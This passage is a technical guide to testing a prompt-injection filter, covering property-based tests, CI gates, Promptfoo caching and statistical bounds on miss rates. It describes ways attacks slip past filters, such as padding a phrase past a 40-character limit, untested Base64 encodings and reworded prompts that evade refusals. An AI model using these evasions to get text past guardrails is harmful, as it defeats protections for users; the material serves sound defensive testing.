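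The first failure had a second cause, since 71 dots also push the phrase past the limit of 40 characters. Shrinking removed the dots and hid this fault. Both faults trip the same `assert`, so Hypothesis treats them as one and reports only the simpler input. A team can avoid this by writing a separate test for each transformation, or by fixing the spacing and running the test again:

```python
def blocks(text):
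    text = " ".join(text.split())     # collapse runs of spaces
    return PHRASE in text[:LIMIT]
```

Now the number of spaces makes no difference, and the counterexample becomes `dots=18, spaces=1`. With 17 dots, the phrase ends at character 40 and the filter blocks it, but an 18th dot pushes the final "e" to character 41, which the filter never reads.

One way to fix this is to check overlapping pieces of the text. If each piece has 40 characters and starts 18 characters after the previous one, neighbouring pieces share 22 characters, and a phrase of up to 23 characters always fits inside one of them. A classifier with a length limit can check long documents in the same way, but this takes more calls and creates more chances to block legitimate text.

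Suppose instead that the developer had cut the text to 40 characters before collapsing the spaces. The letters of the phrase take up 20 characters and the three gaps take up the rest, so the filter would miss the order whenever

dots + 20 + 3 × spaces > 40

Both 18 dots with 1 space and 6 dots with 5 spaces give 41. In either case, lowering only one of the numbers makes the test pass. Hypothesis counts the case with 6 dots as simpler because it compares the dots first, but a search that lowers one number at a time could stop at either. Hypothesis also tries changing several values together, which may move it from one case to the other. MacIver and Donaldson point out that the result is only locally minimal in general, so the reported counterexample is short and easy to read but may not be the simplest.

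Hypothesis saves a failing input to disk and tries it first the next time the test runs. If the input still fails, Hypothesis goes straight to shrinking it. Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests* advises against relying on these saved files for lasting protection, because upgrading the library or editing the test can make them invalid. To keep an input permanently, a developer can write its values above the test, as in `@example(dots=18, spaces=1)`, and Hypothesis will try them on every run. Hypothesis doesn't shrink inputs written this way, so it is best to add the shrunk version.

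If a test fails on a remote server, Hypothesis can print a code that reproduces the failure on the developer's machine. This is only a temporary aid, because the code may stop working after an upgrade. Extra CODEOWNERS turns a useful shrunk failure into a small ordinary test before anyone fixes the fault. It forbids developers from replacing the made-up input with real input from the affected system, because real input could contain private data.

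With both faults fixed, the toy filter blocks all 101 × 5 = 505 texts that the strategies can produce. None of these texts contains a misspelling or an invisible character, so the result is not evidence that the filter handles either.

### Exact rules and approximate ones

The rules for stable cleaning, blocking in an outage and the time limit mostly concern ordinary code, so a developer can make them hold for every permitted input, and a single violation is a bug. The same is true of batch agreement, except for rounding differences. Time measurements need care because a busy machine can make a fast filter look slow.

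The other three rules hold only approximately for a classifier. Some texts will always lie near the threshold, and nobody can guarantee that every paraphrase will get the same verdict. Hypothesis would probably find an exception in almost any classifier, but the team learns very little from one exception. Applying the rule to a fixed sample and counting the violations, for example 12 in 600 pairs, is more useful. Terragni recommends tracking this rate over time. About 38% of the violations his group checked by hand were false alarms, so a rate above zero is normal even for a good filter.

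Part of an approximate rule can often become exact. Suppose the filter cleans a text before classifying it, and the cleaning turns the original and the transformed text into the same string. A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same string must then agree on the two:

C(t(x)) = C(x) ⇒ F(t(x)) = F(x)

The team can test the left-hand side without running the classifier. In the toy filter, collapsing spaces guarantees that the left-hand side holds when only the spacing changes, and converting full-width letters to ordinary ones would do the same for letter width. No simple cleaning step can turn two paraphrases into the same string, so the team has to run the classifier on paraphrases and count violations.

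A filter that uses a language model as the judge can also give different verdicts on the same text. If the model blocks a borderline text 80% of the time, two independent calls will disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. A team should first submit each text twice unchanged and measure how often the verdicts differ. Otherwise it may blame the added spaces for disagreement that occurs without them. Zheng and colleagues note that hardware and implementation can still cause variation even when the model is set to pick its most likely word each time.

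### Where the rules come from

Some rules follow from the code's design, such as the rule that single and batched calls should agree. Others come from past bugs or published collections. Terragni's group reviewed 1,024 papers and extracted 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. Many concern tasks unlike filtering, but a few are general, such as the rule that paraphrasing the input should not change the output.

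Documentation can also supply rules. Vikram and colleagues gave language models the documentation of 40 Python library functions and asked them to write Hypothesis tests. The best model, GPT-4, produced correct tests for 21% of the properties that the documentation described, though later models may do better. One of GPT-4's faulty tests, for a function that represents lengths of time, generated numbers of days too large for the function to accept, so it crashed for a reason unrelated to the property. A filter test has the same defect if it sends texts longer than the filter's documented maximum without defining the expected result.

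In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, researchers at Oregon State University present LEST, a method that takes its rules from developers' own safety claims. They used the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which the developers describe the models' behavior and how they tested the models. A program extracted 178 statements from the parts about self-harm, violence and bias. Three annotators accepted 56 of these as claims and judged that an outsider could test 29 of them by sending prompts to the model.

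Of the 27 untestable claims, 18 were about internal behaviour or tests that an outsider could not repeat. Another 6 were about a component or configuration apart from the deployed system, and the annotators' criteria give guardrails as an example. A team that runs its own filter doesn't have this difficulty, because it can call the filter directly.

The researchers then searched 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, for prompts that would test each claim. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had a suitable request, even though the benchmark covered the same broad subjects. A team's large attack collection may have similar gaps. It could contain hundreds of injections but none that tests whether the filter reads documents to the end.

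Each claim must also be tested with a suitable oracle. LEST looks for requests that a model refuses in their original form but answers after a transformation. Such an answer is evidence against a claim that the model refuses these requests, but it would only confirm another claim the paper quotes, that models "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". The annotators found refusal to be a suitable oracle for 11 of the 29 claims, 9 of which had a suitable request. They agreed only moderately on this question, so other annotators might have chosen a somewhat different set of claims.

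LEST altered the requests by substituting synonyms, paraphrasing, adding or removing modifiers, changing the grammatical person, and swapping one social group for another. This produced 1,836 new prompts. Three automated judges voted on each reply and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but apparently complied with the altered version. People confirmed only 19 of these cases.

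In 159 of the 312 cases, the alteration had removed the harmful intent, so the model was right to answer. That is 51%, compared with 11% in the earlier general sample of altered prompts. Such alterations are more common among apparent failures because the model usually answers harmless requests.

The same thing would happen with a prompt filter. Suppose a program transforms 1,000 attacks and accidentally makes 107 of them harmless. A filter that correctly allows those 107 and misses 2% of the 893 real attacks will produce 125 apparent misses, and 107 of them (86%) will be false alarms. Somebody has to read the failures to find out how unreliable the list is, because checking a random sample of the transformed texts would not reveal it.

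The automated judges were the other source of error. Among the 135 cases where the harmful intent had survived or was unclear, people judged that 94 of the replies did not actually comply. Testing a prompt filter does not require judging replies, because the filter's verdict needs no interpretation.

The 19 confirmed cases contradicted 6 of the 9 claims that LEST could test in this way. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four of the six claims concern self-harm and mental health in Claude Opus 4.8, and the breakdown by subject contains only one confirmed case for that model and subject. The evidence against all four is therefore a single altered prompt. A fifth claim comes from the results of a bias benchmark, and the researchers applied its wording to a different kind of request. The researchers observed no counterexample to the other three claims, but they do not treat them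 as verified.

An application team can apply the method to its own documentation. "The filter ignores differences in spacing" becomes an exact rule about the cleaning code, and "the filter answers within 200 milliseconds" becomes a time limit once the team adds a maximum input length. A single missed attack doesn't contradict "the filter blocks 95% of injections", so to test that claim the team needs a labelled sample and a decision about which injections the 95% refers to.

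## Running the tests on every change

The tests in a filter's suite differ greatly in running time and cost. Checking that a cleaning function is stable takes milliseconds. Sending 10,000 prompts one at a time to a filter built on a language model takes well over an hour, and the model's owner charges for every call. A team can run the fast tests on every change and the slow ones overnight.

### Commits, pull requests and nights

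Programmers record small changes as commits and open a pull request to propose merging finished work. The plan below runs one set of tests on each commit, another on each pull request and a third every night. It assumes that the teapot filter uses a hosted language model that takes half a second per verdict and handles four calls at a time.

| | Commit tests | Pull-request tests | Nightly tests |
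|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every commit | A proposed change to prompts, rules, thresholds, the model or its libraries | A timer |
| Contents | 20 exact rules, 100 inputs each | 800 fixed cases | 10,000 cases, and the exact rules with 10,000 inputs each |
| Run time | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| Cost per run | $0.02 | $0.25 | $5.17 |
| What blocks the change | Any violation | A failed regression case, a score below the team's standard or an incomplete run | Nothing at once, but a confirmed missed attack blocks the next release |

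The tests that run on every commit check exact rules, for example that cleaning text gives stable results and that the guardrail blocks content during an outage. They use a stand-in for the language model, so they take only machine time.

The 800 cases run on each pull request are 360 attacks that cover every pair of choices, 360 matched legitimate inputs and 80 regression cases, which are inputs that an earlier version of the filter got wrong. Langfuse, which makes tools for testing language-model applications, describes two release policies that a team can combine here. The first blocks a release if any required case fails, which suits the regression cases. The second blocks a release if a case that passed in the approved baseline now fails, and tolerates failures the team has already accepted. The second policy suits the other 720 cases, although a verdict near the threshold may flip by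 chance.

Promptfoo is an open-source tool that runs test inputs through a language-model application and checks the outputs. The sample job in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* starts only when a pull request changes the prompts folder or Promptfoo's own configuration file. If a filter team copied it unchanged, somebody could raise the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 in another file and merge the change untested. The team has to add the files that hold its patterns, thresholds, model name and library versions to the job's trigger.

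The nightly tests use all 2,880 teapot attacks, 2,880 matched legitimate inputs, the 80 regression cases and 4,160 new paraphrases. They cannot block a change, because the day's changes have already merged, so someone must be assigned to read the results each morning. They also repeat every pull-request case, which can reveal that the hosted model has changed on a day when nobody touched the code.

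### A month's bill

Suppose that each filter call uses 500 input tokens and 10 output tokens, at made-up prices of $0.50 and $2 per million. One call then costs

500 × $0.50/1,000,000 + 10 × $2/1,000,000 = $0.00027

Writing a paraphrase takes 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, which cost $0.00045 at the same prices. A CI machine costs $0.01 a minute. In a month, the team pushes 440 commits and runs the pull-request tests 120 times.

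| | Runs | Model calls | Machine time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit tests | 440 | $0 | $8.80 | $8.80 |
| Pull-request tests | 120 | $25.92 | $3.60 | $29.52 |
| Nightly tests | 30 | $137.16 | $18.00 | $155.16 |
| Total | | $163.08 | $30.40 | $193.48 |

If the team sent the 10,000 nightly cases to the filter on every commit, those calls alone would cost $1,188 a month. Programmers would also have to wait an hour for each run, which would probably bother them more than the cost.

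Increasing the document length from 500 to 5,000 tokens would raise the estimated cost of the month's filter calls from $107 to $998. A model that reasons before it answers also costs more. Willison (2025), in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino’s SNAP evals*, ran questions about US food assistance through several models. The 125 answers that came back averaged 425 output tokens, about 306 of them for reasoning. Adding 306 tokens to each verdict would more than triple the price of a filter call.

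The largest expense is likely to be people's time. Reading 20 failures after each nightly run, at two minutes each, takes 20 hours a month. At $60 an hour, that costs $1,200, about six times the bill for models and machines.

### Promptfoo's gates

OpenAI now maintains Promptfoo. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the acquisition on 9 March, and Promptfoo's project page describes the tool as part of OpenAI and still open source under the MIT licence. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends it for open-source security testing, and OpenAI publishes a guide to moving tests from its own Evals platform to Promptfoo. A team that uses an OpenAI model as its filter may therefore get the filter and the testing tool from the same company. The team can inspect Promptfoo's code, but it should still write its own test cases and gates.

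The CI guide contains two sample gates. One calculates a pass rate and stops the change if it is below 95%:

pass rate = successes / (successes + failures) × 100

The other stops the change if there is even one failure.

Promptfoo also has a built-in gate. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and CI systems treat any number except zero as a failure. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the `eval` command returns exit code 100 if a test case fails or the pass rate is below a threshold (100% by default), and 1 for any other error.

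The built-in gate interferes with the 95% sample. GitHub Actions, a widely used CI service, normally ends a job at the first command that returns a non-zero code, so one failed case would stop the job before it calculated the pass rate. The simplest fix is to set `PROMPTFOO_PASS_RATE_THRESHOLD` to 95. A team could instead make `eval` return zero after failed cases and rely on the sample formula, but that formula has a serious flaw.

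### Errors that the formula leaves out

Promptfoo counts successes, failures and errors separately. A failure is a wrong answer, and an error means the test produced no usable answer, for example because the filter was unreachable. Suppose the filter answers the first 200 of the 800 pull-request cases correctly and then goes down. Promptfoo records 200 successes, no failures and 600 errors. The sample formula gives 200/200, or 100%, and the zero-failure gate also passes.

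Willison, for example, gave the wrong name to one API key, the password a program uses to call a hosted model. His run ended with 78 successes, 47 failures and 50 errors, and Promptfoo's summary gave a pass rate of 44.57% (78/175). The sample formula, which leaves out errors, would have given 62.4% (78/125).

As of October 2026, both sample gates in the CI guide still leave errors out of the total, counting only successes and failures. Promptfoo's guide for Looper, another CI system, does the same. The built-in gate may well catch an outage, since Willison's summary counted errors in the pass rate, but the command-line reference does not define which pass rate the threshold uses. The CI guide also uses a `--fail-on-error` option that the command-line reference does not list. A team can test its gate by running the job once with a deliberately wrong key and checking that the job fails.

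Slow filters can also pass the sample gates. Promptfoo marks a test as an error if it exceeds its time limit, and marks all remaining tests as errors if the whole run exceeds its limit. A new pattern that makes the filter hang could therefore produce hundreds of errors and no failures.

A safer gate first checks that every case produced a verdict:

```python
import json, sys

EXPECTED = 800

with open("results.json") as f:
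    stats = json.load(f)["results"]["stats"]

finished = stats["successes"] + stats["failures"]
if stats["errors"] or finished != EXPECTED:
    sys.exit("Incomplete run")
if stats["successes"] / EXPECTED < 0.95:
    sys.exit("Pass rate below 95%")
```

Checking the expected number also catches a test file that failed to load. The team sets `PROMPTFOO_FAILED_TEST_EXIT_CODE` to 0 so that this script makes the decision. The single pass rate is still crude. A 95% threshold allows 36 failures among the 720 non-regression cases, and if all 36 are missed attacks, recall is only 90%. Running the attacks and the legitimate inputs separately, each with its own gate, is better.

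Even this script can miss an outage if the tests call the whole application instead of the filter. If the application blocks everything during an outage, Promptfoo counts each blocked attack as a success and records no errors. The tests with legitimate inputs would all fail, which is another reason to include them.

### Cached verdicts

Promptfoo can cache a model's answers and reuse them when a later run makes the same request. This saves money when somebody restarts a job that failed halfway. But a cached answer may come from an older version of the filter.

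According to Promptfoo's *Caching*, the cache identifies a request by the provider, the prompt, the provider's settings and, where relevant, the test variables. A cached answer lasts 14 days by default, unless somebody clears the cache. If the company hosting the filter retunes its model under the same name, none of those details changes, so the tests could keep passing for two weeks on verdicts the current model would no longer give.

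The same can happen with a filter that the team runs itself. The cache identifies an HTTP request by its address, headers and content, so it doesn't detect a change to the filter's code. If a programmer changes a pattern and the CI job restores an old cache and starts the new filter at the same test address, Promptfoo may return the old filter's verdicts without calling the new one. A cache can also hide an outage. Promptfoo doesn't save errors, but it can reuse saved successful answers while the filter is down.

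The sample jobs make this more likely. The GitHub job labels its cache with a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the prompt files, and uses an earlier cache if none matches exactly. Promptfoo's CircleCI guide uses the branch name and a similar hash. Changing the filter's patterns or thresholds changes neither label unless they are stored in the prompts folder. Another sample in the CI guide shortens the lifetime of saved answers to 24 hours, but a nightly job may still find some of the previous night's answers in the cache.

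Promptfoo's caching page lists caching as on by default, but its command-line reference lists it as off, so a team should set it explicitly. The nightly tests should always use the `--no-cache` option. The pull-request tests should use it too, since the cost estimate above assumes that every call is new and comes to only 22 cents a run. If a team wants a cache, it can put the filter's version number in a request header so that requests to a new version never match cached requests to an old one.

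Repeated tests also need the option. A team may use `--repeat` to send each text several times and measure how often the verdict changes. Promptfoo saves the answer to each repetition separately, so a second run can return the same answers as the first.

### Repeatable runs and new inputs

Hypothesis changes its settings when it detects a CI system. It checks for an environment variable named CI and for variables that particular CI services set. Hypothesis' *Changelog* lists improvements to this detection in September 2025, so older versions may not recognise every service.

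| Setting | On a programmer's machine | In CI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per test | 100 | 100 |
| Inputs | New on each run | The same on each run |
| Time limit per input | 200 milliseconds | None |
| Saves failing inputs | Yes | No |
| Prints a code for reproducing a failure | No | Yes |

In CI, Hypothesis derives the random seed from the test function, so the inputs stay the same until someone edits the test or upgrades Hypothesis or Python. If a test passes on one commit and fails on the next, the new commit is therefore the likely cause.

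The drawback is that repeated runs explore nothing new. Suppose one generated input in 1,000 triggers a fault. Treating the inputs as independent, the chance that a set of 100 includes such an input is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If the set misses the fault, it will miss it on all 440 commits that month. With new inputs each time, 30 runs would have a 95% chance of finding it. But each run would have a 9.5% chance of failing because of a fault that was there before the commit, so a commit that changed only a help page could fail.

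Hypothesis' reference suggests quick repeatable tests on every commit and longer random tests at night. A team can define the nightly settings once:

```python
from hypothesis import settings

settings.register_profile(
    "nightly",
    settings.get_profile("ci"),
    max_examples=10_000,
    derandomize=False,
)
```

The command `pytest --hypothesis-profile nightly` then selects the nightly settings, as Hypothesis' *Configuring test settings* explains. With 10,000 new inputs, the chance of finding the same fault in one night is over 99.99%. However, a test that sets its own number of inputs keeps that number, so a slow test with `max_examples=50` still runs on at most 50 inputs at night.

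Without the time limit, a filter test that fails on a programmer's machine because an input took longer than 200 milliseconds can pass in CI. If the team has promised a maximum response time, the test has to measure the time itself or set an explicit limit. The CI job also needs an overall time limit, or a pattern that never finishes could occupy the machine until the CI service stops it.

The Hypothesis documentation recommends HypoFuzz for running more than 100,000 inputs per test. HypoFuzz is a companion tool for feedback-guided fuzzing, which favours inputs that reach new parts of the code. This suits the cleaning function because it has many branches, but it helps less with a neural classifier, which runs much the same code for every text.

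Promptfoo's red-team command, which generates attacks on an application and checks its responses, involves the same choice. In the CI guide, the command runs daily. But `redteam run` has a `--force` option that generates new attacks even when it detects no changes, which implies it otherwise reuses the old ones. A team that keeps the generated file between runs should add `--force` to the nightly run, along with `--no-cache` so that the model writing the attacks doesn't return saved answers. The team can use `redteam eval` to replay a saved set.

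### Keeping a failure as a permanent case

The filter in the earlier example misses "give the teapot a purple coat" only when it appears in a quoted email inside a JSON wrapper. The 360 attacks in the pull-request tests will probably not include that combination, but the nightly tests certainly will.

In the morning, somebody reads the text and confirms that it is still an order to paint the teapot. She reruns it without the wrapper, and the filter blocks it, so the wrapper matters. She then shortens the email as far as the failure allows and adds the result to the regression cases before anyone repairs the filter:

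```yaml
- description: "Case 81: quoted email in JSON"
  vars:
    text: file://cases/081.json
  metadata:
    family: purple-coat
    found: nightly-2026-10-02
  assert:
    - type: equals
      value: block
```

The team should run the new case before repairing the filter. If it passes, either the case does not reproduce the failure or the verdict is unstable. Once it fails reliably, a programmer repairs the filter and the pull-request tests confirm that the case now passes. The team should also add a matching legitimate case, such as a quoted email in the same JSON wrapper that asks whether the teapot comes in purple. Otherwise, a filter that blocks every email in JSON could pass the tests.

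The `family` label records which seed family the case comes from, so the team can keep its variants out of the classifier's training data. One fault may cause hundreds of failures in a night, but one or two cases per fault are usually enough.

For a property-based test, the programmer can attach a note to the `@example` line, such as `.via("nightly failure, issue 42")`. These permanent inputs run first and do not count towards the 100 generated ones. If one fails, Hypothesis stops without generating any others, so an unfixed fault would also halt the search for new ones. Adding `.xfail()` avoids this by marking the failure as expected. When a later change fixes the fault, the test fails because the expected failure did not occur, and the programmer removes the mark.

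### Protecting keys and attack text

The pull-request and nightly jobs need an API key to call the hosted filter. Promptfoo advises storing keys as encrypted secrets in the CI system, giving them as few permissions as possible and replacing them regularly. A separate key with a spending limit also reduces the cost if a faulty test repeats its calls all night.

Promptfoo's own samples run `promptfoo@latest`, which downloads the newest version and runs it with access to the key. If an attacker published a malicious version, the job would run it the same day. Naming an exact version prevents this and also keeps routine upgrades of the tool from changing the test results.

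Pull requests are also risky because Promptfoo's configuration can load custom code, so someone who edits it could make the job print the key. GitHub normally withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks. Promptfoo's GitLab guide advises marking keys as "masked and protected", and GitLab normally gives protected variables only to branches the team has designated as protected. These restrictions are sensible, but a job without its key gets only errors from the hosted filter, and the sample gates do not count those errors.

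Stored attack text needs different protection because a file of working prompt injections can act as an indirect injection on the AI assistants that programmers now use, which read repositories, test results and logs. Promptfoo includes a server that lets AI agents fetch detailed test results. The team can keep the attack texts in a separate private repository that only the test job and a few people can read. Logs and pull-request comments then need only the case number and the verdict.

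The sample jobs also use the `--share` option, which creates a web link to the results, and the GitHub job uploads the full report for others to download. A team with private attack texts should remove `--share` and restrict access to the reports. The CI guide gives two settings that strip the model's output and the test variables from the results, but the attack may still appear in the completed prompt, which `PROMPTFOO_STRIP_PROMPT_TEXT` strips. Red-team generation uses a remote service by default, so a team that wants to generate attacks locally has to turn that off.

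Copies can also remain on the test machine. Willison found that Promptfoo keeps its results in a local database. Outside CI, Hypothesis saves failing inputs in a `.hypothesis` folder, which it has excluded from version control by default since April 2026. A CI machine that starts clean for each job discards both, while a permanent one accumulates attack text until somebody deletes it.

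## What a passing or failing run proves

Suppose the team sends 300 attacks to the teapot filter and it blocks them all. The filter may still miss others, because these 300 are only a sample of the attacks people could write. The team can calculate how high the miss rate might be, but the simplest calculation requires independent cases, and cases from a template suite are not independent.

### What 300 clean cases rule out

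If the filter misses a share p of all attacks, the chance that it blocks n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 2%, a clean run of 300 would happen only 0.2% of the time, so the team can rule out 2%. At 0.5%, it would happen 22% of the time, so the team can't rule that out. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If a guardrail has no misses in a run of about 300 test cases, the team can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. For any large run of n cases with no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is approximately 3/n.

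After 300 clean cases, the probability that the failure rate is below 1% depends partly on how good the filter seemed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the change in belief by comparing two possible rates. By that method, a team that thought 1% and 0.5% equally likely before the run should afterward consider 0.5% about 4.5 times as likely as 1%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run would shift the odds toward 0.05% by a factor of only 1.16.

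Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 test cases without a miss. Many public test sets are much smaller. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing language models, has 520 requests. Kaur calculates that a model that responds harmfully to one request in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

If the filter misses one attack in 300, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 1.6%. That result is still more likely at a true miss rate of 0.5% than at 1%, which would produce three misses on average. The team should repair the fault either way.

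A passing Hypothesis run with the default 100 inputs gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate at best, and repeating the same inputs on every commit doesn't lower it.

### Many cases from few templates

A suite of 50 templates with 20 fill-ins each contains 1,000 attacks. If the filter blocks the first few attacks from a template because it recognises the sentence around the fill-in, it will probably block the others too, so they add little information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the verdicts within a template are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

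Let each of the m cases in a template have variance σ². The variance of their total is mσ² from the cases themselves plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the correlation between them. Dividing by mσ², the variance for independent cases, gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 fill-ins and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 cases therefore measure the miss rate about as precisely as 1,000/6.7 ≈ 149 independent cases would.

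Adding more fill-ins hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would make the 50 templates equivalent to at most 50/0.3 ≈ 167 independent cases. A suite of 100 templates with 10 fill-ins each also has 1,000 cases, but is equivalent to about 270 independent ones.

The size of the effect varies between real test sets. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set gave only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) corrected standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, for related questions. The correction tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another.

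It is tempting to put 149 into the formula for a clean run, which gives a bound of 2.0%. Kaur advises against this because the design effect is only an approximation for variances, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each template has its own miss rate. The bound for 1,000 clean cases depends heavily on the correlation:

| Verdicts within a template | Upper bound on the miss rate |
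|---|---|
| Independent | 0.3% |
| Correlation of 0.3, beta-binomial model | 1.0% |
| Always the same | 5.8% |

The team can't tell from a clean run which row applies, because there are no failures to show whether misses cluster. It has to estimate the correlation from earlier runs with failures, or use the last row to be safe. Even the beta-binomial figure may be too low if all the templates share the same 20 fill-ins, since one difficult fill-in could cause misses across the whole suite.

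### Verdicts that change by themselves

A hosted model can give different verdicts on the same input even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes its word choice least random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which change how many requests the server processes together (quoted in Willison, 2025). This can change the rounding in the model's arithmetic enough to change a close verdict.

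In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small chat models and had another model label each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of the requests received different labels across five runs. Some of this variation came from the labelling model, and a filter test doesn't need one.

Even rare changes are a problem for a gate that allows no failures. If a filter blocks each of 200 attacks 99.5% of the time, the chance of at least one miss in a run is

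1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Such a gate would stop about 76 of the month's 120 pull requests even if nobody had changed the filter. Programmers would soon learn to rerun failed jobs until they passed.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a study of updates to hosted models, describes the dilemma: strict thresholds raise false alarms, and lenient ones may hide serious regressions. Its researchers had set their own thresholds by intuition. The table compares three gates for the 200 attacks, giving the chance that each gate stops the change:

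| Gate | Filter unchanged | Two attacks now always get through | Miss chance rises from 0.5% to 3% for every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures allowed | 63% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Three runs, majority verdict for each attack | 1.5% | 100% | 41% |
| One run, up to three failures allowed | 1.9% | 26% | 85% |

Repeated runs work well for detecting a fault that breaks a few cases completely, while a tolerance is better for detecting a small decline across the whole suite. A team can use repeated runs for its regression cases and a tolerance for the rest.

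Majority voting in security tests can understate how often attacks get through. If the filter misses an attack 20% of the time, a majority vote over three runs will miss it only about 10% of the time. In live use the filter checks each request once, so an attacker needs about five attempts on average to get through. The team should therefore record how often each attack succeeds as well as the majority verdict.

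Three runs may also be too few for borderline cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two language models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times per question. On average, it took 11 repetitions for the majority choice to have a 95% chance of matching the result from all 50. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so clearer cases should need fewer repetitions.

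Unstable verdicts tend to cluster in a few cases. In Larsen's more detailed test of one model, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Suppose two of the 200 attacks get through half the time and the rest never do. The average number of failures per run is still one, and the strict gate stops 75% of runs. Taking the majority of three runs doesn't reduce this figure. But the team can easily find the two attacks by repeating the suite, then decide whether to repair the filter or score them separately.

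Rerunning the same attacks doesn't replace testing new ones. In Miller's worked example, asking each question many times removes at most two-thirds of the variance in the average score, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Five runs of the same 200 attacks are not 1,000 independent cases. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) also applies the design effect to repeated attempts at the same problem.

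Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to steady the scores, since this can change the average score. The team should test the filter at the temperature it uses in live service. If the filter answers with a single word and the provider reveals each word's probability, the team can record the probability of "block" and remove most of the noise without repeated calls.

A verdict that stays the same in every run may still depend on the wording of the filter's instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a safety judge that gave the same verdict in three reruns, then reversed it when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy. A team that rewords its filter's instructions should rerun the tests even if the instructions still mean the same thing.

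### Comparing the old version with the new

A fixed threshold is awkward for a filter with known failures. Suppose the old version misses 80 of 1,000 attacks and the new one misses 100. The team wants to know whether the new version is worse or the difference is due to chance.

McNemar's test uses only the attacks on which the two versions disagree. If the change made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The totals of 80 and 100 can come from very different results:

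| Missed by both | Missed only by the old version | Missed only by the new version | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 30 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 60 | 80 | 11% |

The first result is strong evidence that the new version is worse, but the second could easily be chance. Comparing the two totals as if they came from separate sets of attacks would miss this difference.

The test has little power when there are few disagreements. On the 200 attacks in the earlier example, a one-sided version at the 5% level would almost never stop an unchanged filter, but it would have only about a 3% chance of stopping a change that made the filter miss two of them every time. It therefore can't replace the strict rule for regression cases.

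McNemar's test also assumes that the disagreements are independent. If 25 of the 30 new misses come from one template, the team may have found only one fault. One remedy is to draw whole templates at random, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculate the difference each time. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) compared systems for answering business questions on 80 tasks built from ten families of templates. When the researchers resampled individual tasks, their system was clearly ahead, by 23.7 percentage points. Resampling the families instead gave an interval from 12.5 points behind to 56.2 points ahead, though the researchers caution that ten families are too few for a reliable interval.

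Before using any such gate, the team can compare repeated runs of the unchanged filter. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a tool for comparing test results, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares a model with itself for this reason. If the gate often finds a difference between runs of the unchanged filter, its threshold is too strict or its calculation is wrong.

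A result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that the new version is as good as the old one, because the suite may be too small to detect a difference. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 independent questions, even with a paired comparison. Changes in small rates are even harder to detect. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with the same reliability takes about 3,679 prompts for each model when the comparison is unpaired. Ruling out a 1% rate for one model takes only 299 prompts.

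A team can handle this uncertainty by adding a third verdict, which Bhardwaj (2026) calls "inconclusive" in *AgentAssay*, a report on a testing tool for AI agents. For the teapot filter, the team might decide that a two-point fall in recall is unacceptable. The gate would then pass a change if the whole confidence interval for the fall lay below two points, fail it if the whole interval lay above two points, and otherwise require more cases.

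Sequential testing can reduce the number of trials needed by checking the evidence after each case and stopping once it is strong enough. Bhardwaj reports 78% fewer trials with this method. The team has to choose the stopping rule in advance, because checking an ordinary 5% test after every case and stopping at the first significant result would cause many more false alarms.

### Which attacks the bound covers

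If the team runs all 2,880 teapot attacks through a filter with stable verdicts, it knows exactly how many the filter misses. It needs a confidence bound only to generalise to other attacks, and that bound applies only to the population the team sampled at random. A clean run on the 360 pairwise cases and the 80 regression cases gives no bound for live traffic, because those cases are not random samples of real attacks.

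If the generator never uses Base64, a filter that misses every Base64 attack can still pass any number of generated tests. If 40% of real attacks use Base64, that filter will miss at least 40% of real attacks.

Kaur compared two public test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where 1 means the same wording, the average similarity was 0.18 within the test sets and 0.057 between them and the real queries. The queries were samples of ordinary use, so the test sets may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble these queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to test this against.

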